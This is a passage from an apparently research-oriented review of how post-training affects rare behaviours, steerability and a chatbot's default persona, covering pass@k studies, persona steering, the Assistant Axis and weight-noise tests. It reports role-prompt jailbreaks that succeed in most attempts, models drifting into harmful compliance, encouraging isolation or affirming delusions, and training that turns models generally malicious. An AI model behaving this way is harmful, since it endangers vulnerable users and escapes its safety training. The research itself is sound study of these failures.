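The largest body of work on repeated sampling concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training on checkable answers that Olmo 3 received after DPO. RLVR doesn't use human preferences, but the dispute over its effects is relevant because it is about whether training that improves the usual answer makes the rarer ones unobtainable.

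In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base or instruction-tuned models with RLVR versions of them on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. In one run on competition maths, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on held-out problems from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1 to 63.9. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and an RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and adds no new ones.

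Curves cross like this when one model solves some problems easily and others almost never. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.1, 70 and 90 per cent, and the other with probabilities of 5, 10 and 25 per cent. The first model has a pass@1 of 53 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the second. But its pass@100 is only 70 per cent, while the second model's is close to 100.

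Yue and colleagues' evidence is more mixed than their conclusion. Models trained with three of the six RL algorithms they compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems. Longer training did lower pass@256, and adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap.

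Maths benchmarks check only the final answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems to see whether the models had reached them by luck. On a set of school maths problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. These numbers are small, but they suggest that luck explains little of the difference. The programming results also support this, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

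Another reply is that the training was too short or the tasks too familiar. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the argument that, with new kinds of task and enough time, RL can lead a model to solutions it did not have before. The usual example is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 that was trained with RL for a long time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model also lost the ability to solve others, so the total did not show the gain. Updating the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas pass@256 could fall when the model was updated on problems it already solved often.

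Many of the reported crossings may not be real, according to the most careful test so far. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, the statistician Chen Yang (2026) re-examined nine public RLVR models at the usual limits on response length. Only one met his standard for a real crossing, by a narrow margin, and none did after he corrected for the number of tests. The length limit had a large effect because base models ramble and run out of tokens more often. On the same 1,000 problems, one model showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

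Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new problems at the highest limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL, did fall behind their base model, and the crossover came between about 11 and 63 tries. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss within 128 tries. Long training therefore didn't protect ProRL, but not every model showed the loss.

Yang also found that the loss comes from a small share of problems that the model stopped solving. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Most hard problems became easier, but the trained model failed in every sample on 2 to 3 per cent of those the base model could solve, usually because it settled on the same wrong answer every time. It still failed on most of these when given up to 4,096 tokens of a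 correct solution as a start.

### What carries over to preference training

The sampling formula applies to any answer someone can recognise, including a viewpoint or a style. Yang's result also suggests checking individual prompts, because the average across prompts can improve while a few alternatives become unobtainable.

The size of the losses doesn't carry over to preference training, because the rewards work differently. RLVR gives every correct solution the same reward, so losing one of them is a side effect, whereas preference training deliberately gives the less popular answer a lower reward. But preference training also usually keeps a KL penalty, which Yue and colleagues left out of most of their runs.

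Opinions and styles also have no equivalent of a maths checker. Suppose someone draws 175 responses to find a view that the model expresses 1.7 per cent of the time, and uses a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other responses. On average, the classifier will flag about two responses by mistake, alongside at most three real examples.

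## Can instructions still bring out the other behaviours?

Unlike drawing more samples, giving an instruction changes the prompt, which can make a rare answer the most likely one. For example, a chatbot may suggest recipes with meat by default but switch to vegan ones as soon as a user mentions being vegan. Another chatbot with the same default may keep suggesting meat. Testing only their default behaviour can't distinguish the two, because the test prompts never mention that the user is vegan.

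A model's default view is a poor guide to which views it can more easily be told to express. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave survey questions to seven chat models, then told the models to write statements from the viewpoint of people on either side of each question. The models were easier to steer towards the side they had chosen in the survey only 51.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

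### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues measured both the default and steerability as training went on. Their dilemmas come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede described. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends, or poles, of one dimension. For example, a question about whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open belongs to uncertainty avoidance. Another dimension contrasts deference to authority with equal standing.

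They trained twelve copies, one towards each pole for each combination of model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and a form of RLHF on Llama-3.1. Each copy answered about 220 to 250 questions three times, with the answer options in both orders.

They then gave each saved checkpoint three tests on questions outside its training set. In the default test, they asked the model which of the two actions it would take, without mentioning a viewpoint. In the steering test, they added a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and told the model to follow it without exception, whatever it would otherwise recommend. In the recognition test, they stated the same principle but asked only which answer fits it better, and explained that they were not asking for the model's own preference.

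All three tests compare the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, averaged over both orders of the options. A question counts as steerable only if the model, told to follow each pole in turn, picks the matching answer both times. To count as recognised, a question must likewise get the matching answer for both poles. A model that ignores the principle gives the same answer both times and so scores zero, while a model that guesses at random scores about 25 per cent.

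### The default moves early and steerability follows

With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the questions well before finishing their first pass through the data. Steerability then collapsed too. The table tracks the average of Llama-3.1's twelve copies. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the model answered in its own words and GPT-5.6-Luna rated each answer from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 means the answer was balanced, and 7 means it fully supported the trained side (third column) or the opposing side (fourth column).

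| Stage of SFT | Steerable questions | Own words, no viewpoint given | Own words, told to take the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 updates | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 updates | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

By 1,314 updates, the model gave the trained side's answer to almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side it was told to follow. When it wrote freely and was told to take the opposing side, its answers still leaned that way on average, though less strongly than before. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-form answers for the opposing side weakened later, only at the last two checkpoints.

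The loss of steerability spread as widely as the change in the default. Llama-3.1's steerability fell to about 1 per cent on the excluded topics of work and family. Reading the answer from single letters does not explain the loss. Three of the twelve finished models hardly ever began a reply with A or B, but steerability was no higher than 0.9 per cent in the six that still gave those letters at least 80 per cent of the probability.

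These results show that the default persisted despite one forceful instruction. Dierking and colleagues did not vary the length of the instruction or add worked examples, so we don't know how much more prompting it would have taken to bring out the alternative.

### The same default with different steerability

The DPO runs show most clearly that models with nearly the same default behaviour can differ in how steerable they are. Here β is the penalty's weight, whereas Dierking and colleagues define it as the inverse of that weight. Their settings ran from 2, the strongest penalty, down to 0.05. At every setting, the default ended up almost entirely on the trained side, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a β of 2 and fell below 25 per cent with a β of 0.05. These two models would get nearly identical results on a test of default behaviour. The less steerable one is probably closer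 to normal practice, given the usual range of β.

The RLHF runs are harder to interpret. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.001 raised the share of default answers on the trained side from 52 to 92 per cent. Multiple-choice steerability declined at every β, and faster at lower values. In free text, however, instruction-following declined less at lower values. Its average rating over both sides fell from 6.28 to 4.31 with a β of 0.1, but only to 5.38 with a β of 0.001.

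The likely reason is that this RLHF was restricted to the two listed answers. Before computing the reward and the KL penalty, the training program rescaled the probabilities of those two answers so that they added up to one. The penalty therefore limited changes in their relative probabilities but did not stop both from becoming unlikely. With a β of 0.1, the finished models gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 13 per cent, and the judge rejected 31 per cent of their free answers as malformed. Some of the lost steerability was probably due to general damage to the model. An ordinary KL penalty, which covers everything the model might write, should prevent much of that damage.

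Disagreement in the preference data did little to protect the other behaviours. When the labels for a random quarter of the training questions favoured the opposing answer, the reward models still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. With the weakest penalty, the default reached 93 per cent, about the same as with unanimous labels. It reached 70 per cent when the labels were split 55 to 45.

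### Can't or won't?

A model can fail a steering test because it can't recognise which answer the instruction calls for, or because it recognises that answer but still gives its usual one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and found mostly the first kind. In Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76 to 11 per cent during SFT, and the model failed to recognise the called-for answer on most of the questions where instructions could no longer steer it.

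They then tried to repair the models by training the finished Llama-3.1 copies on recognition questions alone, for both poles. Recognition and steerability on new questions both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent within a few updates, and ended at 94 and 95 per cent. The default stayed on the trained side for 90 per cent of questions, though it was less stable in a few copies and fell to 35 per cent in the one trained towards short-term thinking. Free answers also recovered. Their average rating for following instructions was 6.63, above the untrained model's 6.28, but this leaves out the 13 per cent of answers that the judge rejected.

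So brief further training can make an alternative accessible again without losing the default, which is good evidence that the models still had the opposing views. The evidence that they had stopped recognising those views is weaker. The recognition test also asks for a choice between two listed answers, and the training had taught the models to choose the same side every time. A model with that habit would fail the test even if it understood the principle. The score of 11 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests a fixed habit rather than confusion. The models could also argue for the opposing view in their own words, which they should not have been able to do if they couldn't tell what it called for.

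A second dataset further weakens the link between recognition and steerability. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with political questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before training, Llama-3.1 recognised both groups' answers on only 13 per cent of questions but could be steered to both on 46 per cent. So on at least 33 per cent of the questions, it followed both instructions but did not recognise both answers. Training towards one group then lowered steerability to 31 per cent but raised recognition to 33 per cent. Recognition training again raised both measures, recognition to 64 per cent and steerability to 66 per cent.

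The repair may also have worked partly because of the prompts' wording, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. The recognition and steering prompts both state a principle and ask for the answer that fits it, so the repair may just have taught the models to obey a stated principle again. The free-text recovery is some evidence against this, because that prompt tells the model to adopt a viewpoint as its own. A better control would train the damaged models to choose by an unrelated principle, such as picking the shorter answer. If that also restored steerability on cultural values, it would mean the models had not lost the ability to recognise those values.

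### What ordinary preference training includes

The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided. Every example asked for the model's own choice and rewarded the same pole, and none asked the model to take a viewpoint. A model could therefore reduce its loss by learning to pick that pole whatever else the prompt contained. The data for a commercial assistant also include requests to write in a certain style or argue a certain case, and raters generally prefer responses that do as the user asked. The experiments show what can happen when training never rewards following such instructions. Dierking and colleagues did not test how much mixing ordinary instructions into the same training would protect against this.

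The SFT results are more relevant to preference training than the name suggests. For Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, the loss compared the two listed answers with each other. If $a$ is the answer for the trained pole and $b$ is the other one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(a) - \log \pi(b)\big)$$

This is the DPO loss with a β of 1 and no starting model to compare against. Making $b$ less likely lowers it, as does making $a$ more likely, so these models received negative feedback too. GPT-4.1 mini also lost steerability after ordinary SFT, which only makes the chosen answer more likely, so explicit negative feedback is evidently not necessary for steerability to fall. Each combination of settings was run only once, so the size of the differences between methods is uncertain.

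### Released models told to take a view

The distinction between the default and the response to instructions was already present in Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public on 1,498 Pew survey questions. For a question with $N$ answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", they scored the match between two distributions of answers as

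$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a scale of four, a model that always gives the next answer along scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

Santurkar and colleagues found that, by default, models tuned on human feedback tended to match public opinion less well than base models did. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. The researchers then tried to steer each model towards a demographic group in one of three ways: they gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, described it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. Most models moved closer to the group's opinions, but only modestly, and the groups that were poorly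 represented before remained so.

This is a stricter test than picking one of two answers, because the model has to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. A model that gives every Democrat the same typical view gets the distribution wrong, even though that view leans the right way. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, also showed models how the group had actually answered the five most similar questions, because a persona description alone can produce stereotypes.

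The models in the 2023 comparison are old, and later chat models respond more strongly to a stated view. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits, such as agreeableness. They put one or more statements typical of a trait, or of its opposite, into the instructions, then asked the model whether it would make other statements. Their steerability index is roughly how much the instructions changed the share of answers on the requested side.

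With a single statement, Llama 3 8B Instruct moved by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Miehling and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that models resist some directions more than others, but the index also depends on how much room a model has to move. A model that already agrees with 78 per cent of a trait's statements can't move up by more than 0.22. The sum of the two scores is more informative, because a perfectly steerable model would cover the whole range and total about 1. With one statement, Llama 3 8B Instruct totalled 0.78 and IBM's Granite 7B only 0.21. Llama was much easier to steer, but both are finished models, and without results for their base models we can't tell whether training made the difference.

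### Where preference training helps

Liu and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between models with and without preference training. They gave each model a persona made of a demographic label and an opinion, and asked for statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion or its opposite. The statements supported the requested opinion 81.1 per cent of the time after SFT, 87.8 per cent after DPO and 90.3 per cent after RLHF.

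The comparison between SFT and DPO is more reliable, because it uses two versions of Tülu 2 built on the same base model. The RLHF models were Meta's chat models, which had different training data. Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to better instruction-following. The improvement extended to unusual combinations, such as a political liberal who wants higher military spending. On such political personas, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 63.8 per cent with SFT and 69.5 per cent with DPO. The DPO version still did far better on typical combinations, scoring 93.5 per cent.

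Preference training therefore made these alternatives easier to reach by request, the opposite of what happened in the one-sided experiments. But users may get a narrow version of the view. The RLHF models' statements for a persona were up to 58 per cent less varied in meaning. This fits the prediction from the optimum of RLHF that a model can keep several views but express each in only a few ways. RLHF also helped more with opinions typical of liberals and women than with those typical of conservatives and men.

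Base models often don't act on a plain request, so even an alternative behaviour that they frequently produce by chance can be hard to get by asking for it. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested base and instruction-tuned models on 22 tasks that each had many valid answers, which a program could check. Given only a description of the task, the base models produced a valid answer less than 20 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned models more than 70 per cent.

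### Learning a view from examples

The findings differ when the prompt contains examples instead of a named view. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples. Some only elicit a skill the model already has, such as translation. Others give new information, such as one person's earlier survey answers, that should override what the model would otherwise predict. Sorensen and colleagues use the term in-context steerability only for the second use.

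They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on more than 90 tasks of this second kind. Each prompt described a task and gave a series of examples, and the model had to predict the next one. For the instruction-tuned models, they tried three prompt formats and kept the best result, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain a poor score. After instruction tuning, accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in only 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, with examples in the same format, it rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. So the instruction-tuned models could still use examples, but they were worse at adjusting their predictions to fit them.

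Much of the damage was that the models became overconfident. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, Gemma's accuracy at predicting a person's next answer fell only from 42.1 per cent in the base model to 40.4 per cent in the instruction-tuned model. But its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the typical probability fell from 22 per cent to under 2 per cent. The instruction-tuned model made nearly the same guesses as the base model but gave far too little probability to the other answers. With a short list of valid answers, a higher temperature might correct part of this overconfidence, but not the drops in accuracy.

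Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning creates expectations too strong for the examples to override, or that it focuses too much on tasks with one right answer, but they don't test either explanation. Their comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

Further training largely restored the models' ability to adapt. The paper's method, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT on about 39,000 sequences. Each sequence contains several examples from the same person or source, and the model learns to predict every example from the ones before it. The method normally starts from a base model, but the researchers also applied it to the instruction-tuned models. Without the extra training, the instruction-tuned models' average loss on multiple-choice tasks was 2.62 times that of base models with Spectrum Tuning. With it, the ratio was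 1.08, lower than the 1.19 for base models without Spectrum Tuning. As with recognition training, this didn't require going back to the original weights, but it took many more examples.

The results for named views and for examples are compatible because the two kinds of prompt require different things of the model. A request to argue for higher military spending states what the answer should be, and preference training usually rewards a model for complying. With a list of someone's past answers, the model has to infer how that person thinks and how sure to be about it. Training on ordinary preference data seldom rewards this kind of inference, yet someone who wants a model to represent an individual or a minority often has only examples to give it.

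Even for stated viewpoints, the reward depends on whether the reward model's scores reflect the request. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested this by adding descriptions of 180 demographic groups to the prompts of several reward models. The descriptions had little effect on which opinions some of the models favoured, and most of the models matched the groups' opinions better without the descriptions. If a reward model gives the same scores whichever group the prompt describes, training against it will pull a language model towards its default even on prompts that ask for something else.

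## How firmly is the default persona held inside the network?

An instruction changes the text a model receives. Researchers who have an open model's weights can also change its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. At each layer, the network produces a list of several thousand activations for every token, and we can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The line from the average point for polite answers to the average point for rude answers is a direction for rudeness.

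Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations as the model writes:

$$h' = h + m v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the direction, a vector of length 1, and $m$ is the strength of the push. A negative $m$ pushes in the opposite direction. Typical activations are much longer in some networks than in others, so $m$ is only meaningful relative to their usual length. The projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activations already lie along $v$.

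### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a chatbot's default character from the other characters it can play. They used the finished chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that the characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

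Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses by whether the model took on the role fully, partly while still identifying as an AI, or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations separately for the full and partial responses, and kept any average based on at least ten responses. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They also averaged the activations from another 1,200 responses in which the model answered as itself.

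Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. In all three models, the first direction had bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The default character lay close to the analysts' end, within 3 per cent of the full range. On the next nine directions, it lay well inside the range.

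Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average default activation minus the average activation of the fully played roles, so the default must lie towards one end. The axis also closely matches the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer. This is more informative because the component came from the role vectors alone. Some of the match may come from including both full and partial versions of the same role, since these differ in whether the model still identifies as an AI.

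### Pushing a model along the axis

To test how easily the models would give up their identity, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally play while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed harder, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code.

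All three models took on new identities more often when pushed this way. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama was evenly split between human and nonhuman identities. Strong pushes tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose. Because the test combined a role prompt with a push, it doesn't show how large a push would dislodge the default persona without the prompt.

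Steering towards the Assistant end had the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Each one assigned the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, whereas the same kinds of question without the character got harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. Steering significantly reduced the harmful answers, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless rather than refusing. The unsteered results matter more for judging the default, because they show that a single well-chosen role prompt can make a model that behaves safely more than 95 per cent of the time give harmful answers in most cases.

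### Which conversations move a model

A conversation can also move a model along the axis when nobody is trying to change its character. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

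Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, not on where the model was before. The content of that message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the response had moved from the previous one. Technical questions, how-to requests and requests for edits kept models near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away.

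In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a criminal adviser, and its activations moved far from the Assistant end. They gradually moved back as the user made ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after consistently complying with earlier ones. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an Assistant attractor. But an attractor would draw the model back without outside help, and here the change in the user's requests may have pushed it back. A better test would follow the role prompt with messages that favour neither end.

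A model can drift from its default character even while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on coding sessions far longer than 15 turns and found substantial drift in some of them. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single corrective "anchor" largely restored the usual assistant manner. However, the models were continuing transcripts that other systems had produced, so some of the drift may have been imitation.

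Distance from the Assistant end of the axis is a fairly weak predictor of harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed responses near the Assistant end.

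### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift with a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula raises any projection below the limit τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. The best limit was close to the average projection for ordinary Assistant responses, and it had to apply at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

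Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that movement along the axis causes some of the harmful behaviour, and it suggests that ordinary tasks don't require that movement. But the researchers chose the settings after trying many on these same tests, so the results may overstate the benefit. The jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 88 per cent of the time without capping, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave about 26 to 35 per cent of them working.

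In a few long conversations with simulated users who were distressed or delusional, the uncapped models ended up encouraging isolation or affirming the delusions. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people or answered more cautiously.

### Was the character there before post-training?

The default character's axis also appears in a base model, which suggests that post-training did not create the character from nothing. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the responses that the chat version had written, and repeated the analysis. The first principal component was almost the same in both versions, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. This shows that the base model already distinguished these characters when it read them, but not how often it would have produced them itself.

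Steering provides better evidence. The researchers took the axis from chat models, added it to the activations of base versions of Gemma and Llama, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The direction therefore already affected what the base models wrote, but it was linked to helpful humans, and its link with being an AI seems to have come later.

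*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found the same continuity for individual traits. Directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the fully post-trained model. Together, these results make it likely that post-training selects and strengthens characters the network can already represent, but they don't show that it selects one complete character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of the idea in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers.

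### The persona selection model

*The persona selection model* (2026), a post by Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, turns this into a general theory. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some account of who is writing. Post-training examples then act as evidence about which character the Assistant is. We can write this as Bayes' rule, where $c$ is a character and $y_i$ is the training response to prompt $x_i$:

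$$P(c \mid \text{training}) \propto P(c) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose that two characters start out equally likely, and that each training response is 1.5 times as likely to come from the first as from the second. After ten examples, the odds are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the first. The formula for the optimum of RLHF gave the same figure for a 60/40 split between raters and a β of 0.1. Both rules multiply a starting probability by a factor that depends on the feedback, but the RLHF formula treats each prompt separately, while this theory applies the factor to whole characters. The theory therefore predicts that training on one subject will change behaviour on others, as Dierking and colleagues found with work and family.

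According to the theory, the other characters become improbable but don't disappear, and a prompt can bring them back by supplying evidence for them. In the example, ten equally strong pieces of contrary evidence would make the odds even again, if evidence in a prompt counts as much as evidence in training. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can get a model to comply too. A commenter on the post suggested measuring how many bits of evidence a model needs before it adopts a given view, which would measure how accessible that view is through prompts. Odds of 58 to 1 correspond to about 5.9 bits.

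The best support comes from odd side effects of training. In one experiment the post describes, a model trained to use archaic bird names also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. The training examples didn't mention states, but a writer who used those bird names probably lived in that century.

### Objections to the theory

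One commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in general, which the post cites as support. But most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have predicted no change. Someone defending the post replied that the vulnerabilities in the training data looked deliberate. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, but the request for predictions made in advance is fair. Dierking and colleagues' models ignored a forceful instruction to take the opposing side. The theory can accommodate this too, by assuming that the training evidence outweighed the instruction, but the result is a weak test of the theory without a way to weigh the two in advance.

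The evidence for one of the theory's explanations is mixed. If a prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of bad character, so training on such examples should do less damage. Marks and colleagues report that this technique, called inoculation prompting, works. But in *Objective Matters* (2026), it did not meaningfully reduce changes in a model's answers about manipulative and callous traits, compared with ordinary SFT. The paper's plotted comparison used training on school maths, where there may have been little bad behaviour to excuse.

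The Assistant's preferences can also affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across variants of this test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or that the network itself may have acquired preferences. Only the first explanation fits the simple picture of one character selected from many.

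The theory also doesn't settle whether preference training narrows the range of characters a model adopts. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an analysis without experiments, suggests that inconsistent ratings could widen it. The RLHF formula and Dierking and colleagues' runs with mixed labels both give some reason to doubt this.

### How steering could measure the basin

Suppose a tester pushes a model away from the Assistant end with increasing strength $m$, and let $q(m)$ be the share of answers that still show the default behaviour. The half-way strength $m_{1/2}$ is the push at which $q$ falls to 50 per cent. If τ, which is now the required rate of the default behaviour, is set at 0.5, the basin along this line is all pushes up to $m_{1/2}$.

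*Why Steering Works* (2026) found that the log-odds of one kind of answer change roughly in proportion to the strength of steering at first, before the effect weakens. Within that first range,

$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q} = a - \alpha m, \qquad m_{1/2} = \frac{a}{\alpha}$$

where $a$ is the log-odds of the default without steering and α is the network's sensitivity to the push. If preference training raises the default from 90 to 99.9 per cent of answers, $a$ rises from 2.2 to 6.9. The half-way strength then roughly triples even if α stays the same. The basin would be wider, but only because the default had become more frequent. A fall in α would show something more, that each unit of push had less effect. A tester should therefore report both numbers.

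The comparison should use the checkpoints from just before and just after preference training, with the same prompts and with pushes scaled to each model's typical activations. The tester should repeat it with the axis from each checkpoint, because a direction taken from one may work less well in the other. If the answers turn into nonsense before half of them leave the default, the tester can't report a half-way strength. This is a real risk, since *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that strong steering can degrade a model's output and that people usually choose the strength by trial and error.

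Lu and colleagues did not make this comparison. They plotted how often finished models took on other identities at different steering strengths, but they tested base models with different prompts and categories, and had no checkpoints from either side of preference training. *Tracing Persona Vectors* comes closer. It applied trait directions to successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found that the steered traits were suppressed mainly at the DPO stage, while SFT had uneven effects. This suggests that preference training made those traits harder to bring out at the same steering strength. But the test used individual traits rather than the Assistant Axis and did not look for half-way strengths. If a trait appears more weakly at one fixed strength, it could have a lower starting rate, a lower sensitivity to steering, or both.

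### What one axis can miss

A half-way strength along one axis is only an upper limit on the smallest push that would dislodge the default, because a shorter push in another direction might be enough. Pushes of the same length in random directions would be a useful control.

A character that responds weakly to steering may still be accessible by prompting. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering was slightly better than prompting at producing personality traits, with average scores of 90.8 and 87.9, but much worse at imitating public figures, with scores of 51.4 and 89.1. A prompt can name a person and draw on everything the network has learned about them, which a single steering direction apparently can't do. The effects of training also vary between characters. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model more responsive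 to assigned personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute.

Lu and colleagues accept that the default character probably isn't a single straight line, and that some of it may be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations. Together, the persona directions they found accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chat, though much of the rest presumably reflects subject matter and grammar. Their three models were also well behind frontier models, and none reasoned step by step before answering. The axis may work differently in the much larger reasoning models now in use.

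## How far can a model's weights be disturbed before its default changes?

Steering changes what a network computes without changing its weights. Researchers can also add random noise to all the weights, check whether the model still behaves as before, and repeat with more noise. If a default depended on the exact values of billions of weights, a little noise should change it.

### Adding noise to a chat model

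Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did early work of this kind on how reliably chat models refuse harmful requests. They drew a random direction $d$ in the space of all the weights and moved the model along it by growing amounts α:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\, \lVert\theta_i\rVert\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

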